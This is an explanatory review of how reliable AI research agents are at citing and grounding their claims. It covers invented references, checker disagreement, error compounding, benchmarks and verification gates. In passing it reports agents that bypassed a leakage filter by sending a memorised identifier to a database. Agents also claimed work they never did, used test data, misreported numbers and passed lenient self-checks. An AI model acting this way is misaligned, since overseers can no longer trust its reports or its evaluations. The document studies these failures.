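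Many of these references end up in published papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a social science repository) and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They then used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly parsed titles, and looked up the remaining 1.5% in Google Scholar.

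Some real references never match, because of typing errors or obscure journals. The team therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models became common as a baseline and attributed any later excess to invented references. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to December, the team estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, though the method does not identify which references were invented.

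The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which makes them hard to catch. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When the team checked the published journal versions of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the suspect references were still there. Some invented references now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so even checking whether a reference exists is becoming less reliable.

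### Why retrieval fixes one problem and leaves the other

A model citing from memory generates a plausible author, title and year without checking that they match a real record. With retrieval, the identifier is already in the context and the model only has to copy it. The scaffold can then reject any identifier that doesn't appear in its log of tool outputs. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay therefore expected retrieval to reduce or even eliminate references to papers that don't exist.

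The rise that Zhao and colleagues found complicates this, because it was steepest from mid-2024 and they suggest that AI search tools and research assistants may have contributed. Their evidence is mainly the timing. A person can use such a tool and still ask a chatbot for a few more references, and an agent with a search tool can simply not use it, as happened with GLM-5.1.

Checking identifiers against the log can't prevent misattribution, because whether a source supports a sentence depends on what the sentence claims. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that embedding search retrieves papers on the same subject as a claim whether they prove it, refute it or study something else. Word search has the same weakness. In a test described in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues,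 2026), supporting and refuting passages shared almost the same small proportion of words with the claim.

The agent also writes from many passages at once and has to track which one each detail came from. More searching may make this harder. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 14 models in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

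*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that valid links to relevant pages may give readers a false sense of trust. Walters and colleagues found agents that gave outdated answers and cited pages contradicting them.

The vaccine example looks like the easier kind of misattribution to fix. If the scaffold shows the model short labels such as "source 4" and adds the real identifier itself, the model can't mistype an eight-digit number. The model can still pick the wrong label or make a claim that goes further than its source.

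### How a checker works

To check an answer, the checker splits it into claims, finds the passage behind each citation, decides whether the passage supports the claim, and records the result. Errors in the first two steps can make a good citation look bad.

In Jeong's audit, a bug reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to fragments of references, with no claim to assess. The judge marked these as unsupported until Jeong fixed the extraction and reran it. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of a passage can make the unsupported rate several times too high. Giving one verdict per sentence is also a problem when a sentence makes two claims, like the one about K-17 dissolving and staying stable, because the source may support only one of them.

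An agent can make the matching step easier by quoting the exact words it relies on, which code can then find in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to do this for 222 questions about four clinical guidelines. All the models received the same retrieved sections. These are shares of each model's claims:

| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Fully supported once missing evidence was found |
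|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The middle column effectively measures citation recall. Claude Opus 5 quoted its sources almost perfectly, but the quotations fully supported barely a third of its claims. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose, but not starting at 12 weeks.

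For the last column, a model searched the retrieved sections for the missing details and usually found them. Most of these claims were therefore grounded in what the model that wrote them had read, but a reader couldn't tell that from the quotation. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it did worse even on sentences of similar length. Prompting the models to quote support for every point in a sentence improved most models' results, by varying amounts.

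### How far to trust the checkers

Reported citation accuracy for research agents varies widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* reports 40% to 80% across a different set of systems. Some of that difference may come from the checkers used to assess the citations.

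Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same set of answers. Four open models had written the answers, using either the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2 or no agent pipeline. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers also judged the same 300 cited sentences, and another checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that one had flagged.

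On 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels, the five checkers made very different trade-offs:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Suppose 10 of an answer's 100 citations are unsupported. At these rates, AttrScore-3B would catch about five of them and wrongly flag nine supported citations. DeBERTa-NLI would catch nearly all ten but wrongly flag about 68 supported ones, so most people would soon stop reading its warnings.

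But these rates can't apply to the agents' answers. A checker that rejected 75% of supported claims would have flagged most of the agents' citations, but none of the five flagged more than about 18%. The labelled claims must have been much harder to judge. A checker's accuracy on one kind of material is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

The same problem limits a guarantee that Goo and colleagues propose. They collect citations that people have marked as unsupported, sort them by the checker's score, and set a threshold that catches a chosen share of them. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score, and the checker flags everything at or below it. This works if new errors resemble the examples. When the team set the threshold using easy examples, it caught only 37% of a harder set. Resetting the threshold using errors like those the agent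 makes restores the guarantee, but it leaves more citations for people to review.

A more expensive model doesn't necessarily judge citations better. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of them deliberately misleading. One pair cited a calculus textbook for the claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, though the textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models' agreement with the reference labels on factual support, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The most expensive model cost about 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the test found no reliable difference between any of the eight on this task.

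How well a model judge agrees with people also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.81 to 0.86 between their judge and two annotators, who were also authors of the paper and had only a short quotation to compare with each claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found 0.79 to 0.88 for a model that classified citation failures. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that judges and annotators agreed on 80% to 95% of claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers read claims from long reports and agreed with the model only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. Leaving out one system, whose claims confused the researchers, raised this to 75%.

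People aren't a perfect standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that specialists were checking in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 80%, because four in five were unsupported.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over several rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable models. Some of the gain may come from looking at the claims more than once, but deciding whether a piece of evidence settles a claim is also much easier than searching the literature for it. The published version, *DeepFact* (2026), reports that the team's own checking agent reached 83.4% on its benchmark. This agent searches beyond the cited sources, so it can also catch claims that match their citation but conflict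 with other research.

### The case for claim-level audit trails

A log of tool calls shows what an agent did, but not which result supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents should record this link for every important claim. They describe a report by The AI Scientist, an automated research system, that presented a new method as more efficient to train, although the experiment had used 23% more computation. Even with the logs, reviewers needed hours to work out how the system had reached its conclusion.

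Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
- provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the agent reports / all conflicts between its sources
- audit effort = the average time an expert needs to check a claim

Provenance soundness is essentially citation precision. The other three cover things that a citation score misses. The last sentence of the K-17 answer had no citation, but an audit trail could link it to the passage, record and calculation behind the 16.5 mg, which would raise coverage from 3/4 to 4/4. The claim that K-17 is stable for a week would still be unsupported, even though the trail links it to Paper B.

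This position paper reports no measurements of its own and probably understates how much work such records require. It responds to the objection that they require too much by saying that automated checks take milliseconds per claim. That may be true of checking that a link exists, but a model or a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors looked for errors in 50 claims from each of three research agents, using the record each agent left. Based on the errors they missed, the paper concludes that a record isn't enough, because the relevant evidence also has to be easy to find and identify. A complete log of a thousand tool calls could contain everything an auditor needs but still make it hard to find.

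A useful record would add the checker's verdict to each claim's provenance. Because checkers disagree so much, it should also name the checker and its settings, so that someone can run a different one later.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation and the cited passage, and then checks whether the source is reliable. Checking reliability matters because even a citation to a withdrawn paper can pass all three tests.

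## How reliable is the result of a long chain of grounded steps?

The chemist's agent needed only a few steps to reach 16.5 mg. An agent that carries out a whole study may take hundreds, and a mistake in any of them can make the result wrong.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and nobody catches a mistake. The chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 98% per step, only about 36% of runs get through 50 steps without an error:

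0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364

Now suppose a check follows every step and catches a share c of the errors, and the agent fixes whatever the check catches. The chance becomes:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

| Share of errors caught | Errors left per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 61% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 90% |

Even a mediocre check helps a lot, but these figures depend on independence, which is a poor assumption. Suppose the agent takes the molar mass of the hydrochloride salt by mistake and saves it in its notes. Every later calculation uses the wrong value, though each step is correct given its input. A check that repeats the calculation from the same notes will give the same wrong result. If two independent checks each catch 80% of errors, only 4% get past both, but two checks that share a wrong input can both miss the same error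 every time.

Clustered errors can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent gets every step right on the easy half of its tasks and 96% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 98%, but the agent now completes 50 steps without error on 56% of tasks.

### Longer tasks and tool errors

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 science tasks in an environment with 1,780 tools. A task counted as solved only if the model answered every sub-question correctly. Most of the models date from 2025.

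| Model | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Average of all models | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

The formula roughly fits Claude Sonnet 4 but not GPT-5. If GPT-5's short tasks all had three steps, its score on them implies a success rate of about 84% per step. That predicts at most 24% on tasks with eight or more steps, but GPT-5 scored 34.6%. Shen and colleagues discarded any tasks that were easy for four leading models, so the short tasks that remained were hard for reasons other than length, which may partly explain the gap.

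Agents often failed to recover from failed tool calls, even though the environment returned an error message they could have used. Across 6,617 errors, the median model responded to the message 32.9% of the time and corrected the faulty parameter 6.6% of the time. Weaker models tended to repeat much the same call. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3%.

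Claude Sonnet 4's chance of acting correctly right after a mistake was 40% early in a task, 57% at steps six and seven, 9% at steps eight and nine, and 63% after that. These swings may be so large only because each group of steps contained few errors. Qwen3-VL-8B's chance fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low.

These errors are easy to detect because the agent receives an error message, unlike CMBAgent's silent failures in cosmology.

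### Testing a whole research task

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 benchmarks, totalling more than 2,400 problems, that cover literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. The paper reports results for 57 agents. The standard search tools return only papers from before a fixed date, so agents can't use them to find answers in later papers. The leaderboard reports both cost and accuracy.

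Some of the parts help locate a failure. Ai2 describes two versions of the LitQA2 biology questions, one that scores the agent's answers and one that scores only whether it ranks the right papers highly. An agent that ranks the right papers highly but answers badly has a reading problem. The complete projects run from a task description through experiments to a written report, but each of the two sets has only 40 test tasks. Scores therefore have a standard error of up to eight points, so small differences between agents mean little. In their 2026 ICLR paper, Bragg and colleagues concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance, despite progress on individual parts.

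SciConBench is the set of Cochrane questions on which Jung and colleagues blocked access to the published reviews. Their "clean room", a filter between the agent and the web, removes Cochrane's own pages, anything with "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, and search results from after the review's publication date.

In a hand check of 150 tool outputs, the filter caught about 97% of the leaks, and those it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also retrieved a review by using the browsing tool to send the review's identifier, which it had memorised, to a public database. The team has since blocked this method.

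The scoring splits each conclusion into single facts:

precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

recall = share of the review's main conclusions that the agent's answer covers

If the review supports six of an agent's ten stated facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With a recall of 0.4, the combined score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 0.46. The best system in the clean room, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached 0.337. A true fact that the review leaves out also lowers precision, so this score doesn't imply that two-thirds of the system's facts were false. Consumer products such as Google AI Overview could open the reviews, yet they scored only 0.361 to 0.522.

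o3-deep-research is an old system by now. Princeton University's *SciConBench* (2026), a live dashboard, adds new reviews every month and tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories. It reports that a high proportion of the models' conclusions still contain at least one fact that contradicts the expert review.

AutoResearchBench focuses on the start of the chain. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists it as a benchmark for complex, multi-hop discovery, in which an agent has to follow several clues to find the right papers. *TaxoBench* (2026) measures a similar problem. The best of seven research agents, o3, found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and the best of three newer agents tested later found 25.1%. Expert reference lists are an imperfect standard, but an agent that misses most of the core papers can't make up for it by carefully reading the ones it finds.

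### The 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test, which EconoTimes covered in December 2026 in *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed what a successful one would have to show. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit and up to five chances to review and continue their own work. Each submitted a paper, its code and its logs.

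GPT-6 Astra then judged every submission four times against a checklist. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's own 15 papers passed that check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

A paper failed if it missed a single integrity item, so the arithmetic of long chains applies here too. Each paper had about 17.6 items on average. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of its items, which would give 17% of papers with no failures if the items were independent, but the actual figure was 27%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives 12%, and the actual figure was 40%. The actual figures are higher evidently because failures cluster in the same papers.

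Most of the defects concern grounding:

| Defect | Papers | Is it a grounding failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 | Yes |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Yes |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 | Yes |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 | No, because the number can match its log exactly and still be invalid |
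| A comparison or conclusion misleads | 21 | Partly, if it goes further than the evidence |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 | Yes |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 | Yes |

A paper can have several of these defects. Many papers also fell short in ways that have little to do with grounding. In 83, the results missed the targets the scientist had set. In one run, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's method did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. Its paper reported this openly, but the model wrote up the result instead of trying another method.

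The agents often checked their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues found this in 58 of the 64 runs whose logs they read. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then based its completion check on the list in that script. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments.

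Longer runs failed more often, but this is not evidence that errors compound, because the weaker agents ran for longer. Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, and those that failed took 9.2. In a re-analysis in *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that the link between run length and failure disappeared once they compared runs by the same agent and allowed for the task.

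The figure of 114 depends on which model judges the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so GPT-6 Astra's high score probably isn't just due to a model favouring its own work.

The results are also becoming outdated quickly. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, and integrity is clearly improving from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 passed none of its 15 integrity checks and its successor passed four, while OpenAI's agents went from six passes to 11. But even GPT-6 Astra never met the scientists' full standard.

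A smaller, human-graded test in July had a similar outcome. According to R&D World, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a $3,000 budget to answer the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper. The original authors gave the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because of unsupported conclusions.

### Are the wrong numbers invented?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions, and 211 of these were real results. The files supported 158 of the 211. Another 47 appeared in the files, but with a different meaning from the one the paper gave them, and six didn't appear at all. In one case, a paper reported the error from a single run as the average over three runs. In another, a paper reported the baseline's score as the new method's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that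 when agents make errors, they mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom invent them.

The examples support this better than the totals do. The files contain so many numbers that a made-up one will often match something. When the researchers slightly altered real values to make them wrong, 88% still matched an entry somewhere. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had a match, which is about the same rate, so the totals alone can't rule out invention. One paper reported an overhead of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

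In either case, checking that a number appears somewhere in the files is nearly useless. The number has to be the value for the experiment, metric and run that the sentence describes.

### What a final score misses

A final score can't show how the agent got its answer. Two mistakes can cancel out, or the agent can ignore its evidence and guess correctly. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) makes the related point that completing a benchmark doesn't show which sources supported which claims.

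Reading the finished paper has the same limitation. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) identifies data leakage and a poor choice of benchmark among the ways automated research can go wrong. If an agent tunes its method on the test data, the paper may report the resulting score accurately, and a reviewer would need the code or the logs to find the problem.

A wrong final answer also doesn't show what caused the error. If the chemist's agent answers 18.0 mg, it scores zero whether it misread the IC50, used the wrong salt or miscalculated. LABBench2 addresses this by giving models the same kind of question with and without the paper. For an agent's own run, someone has to find the earliest wrong step.

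### Verification gates

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, propose checking each step before the agent continues. They describe three kinds of gate:

| Gate | What it checks | In the K-17 example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whether the available tools and budget can achieve the next goal | Can any of the tools find an IC50? |
| Reasoning | Whether the step made progress, with another attempt if it didn't | Is the passage about the human enzyme? |
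| Execution | What an action would change, using a saved state and a trial run | Is the record for the free base, and do the units give grams? |

They also suggest recording where the first error occurs and how often a gate leads to a successful recovery. They propose measuring the reliability of the weakest step too, but this is less useful for long tasks. If each of 50 steps is 98% reliable, the weakest step is also 98% reliable, but the whole chain succeeds only 36% of the time.

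This is a position paper with no experiment, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tests give some idea of what a gate could catch. They compared two ways of checking a number against the agent's files. One was a fixed program that looks for the same value with matching words around it. The other was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the three best matches. Applying their error rates to a chain of 50 steps, each 98% reliable, gives a rough estimate:

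| Check after every step | Unsupported numbers caught | Supported numbers wrongly flagged | Chance that all 50 steps are right | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% | 70% | 2 or 3 |
| Fixed program | 87% | 51% | 88% | 25 |

The success figures optimistically assume that the agent fixes every error reported to it. The median model in *SciAgentGym* responded to only a third of explicit error messages. If the agent fixed a third of the errors that Claude Opus 5.5 caught, the chance of success would fall from 70% to 45%. Training on examples of failed calls and their corrections can help. A small model that Shen and colleagues trained with such examples included solved 30.1% of tasks, compared with 26.6% when they left them out.

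A gate could stop the run at every warning instead, but false alarms compound as well. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 4% of runs would reach the end. Sending each warning to a person avoids this, at the cost of that person's time. Suppose a false alarm takes the chemist five minutes to dismiss and running the checks costs almost nothing. Checking a step with Claude Opus 5.5 is then worthwhile if an uncaught error would waste more than about 20 minutes:

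0.02 × 0.64 × loss > 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 minutes

For the fixed program, the loss would have to exceed about two and a half hours. A ruined experiment easily wastes that much time, but a mistake in a search query usually doesn't. It makes sense to put the strictest gates on values that many later steps reuse and before actions that the agent can't undo.

A gate also needs information that didn't come from the step it checks. Claude Fable 5's completion check would have worked if it had used the original plan instead of the launch script. For K-17, the gate should reopen the database record and check the molar mass against it, because the agent's notes may already contain the mistake.
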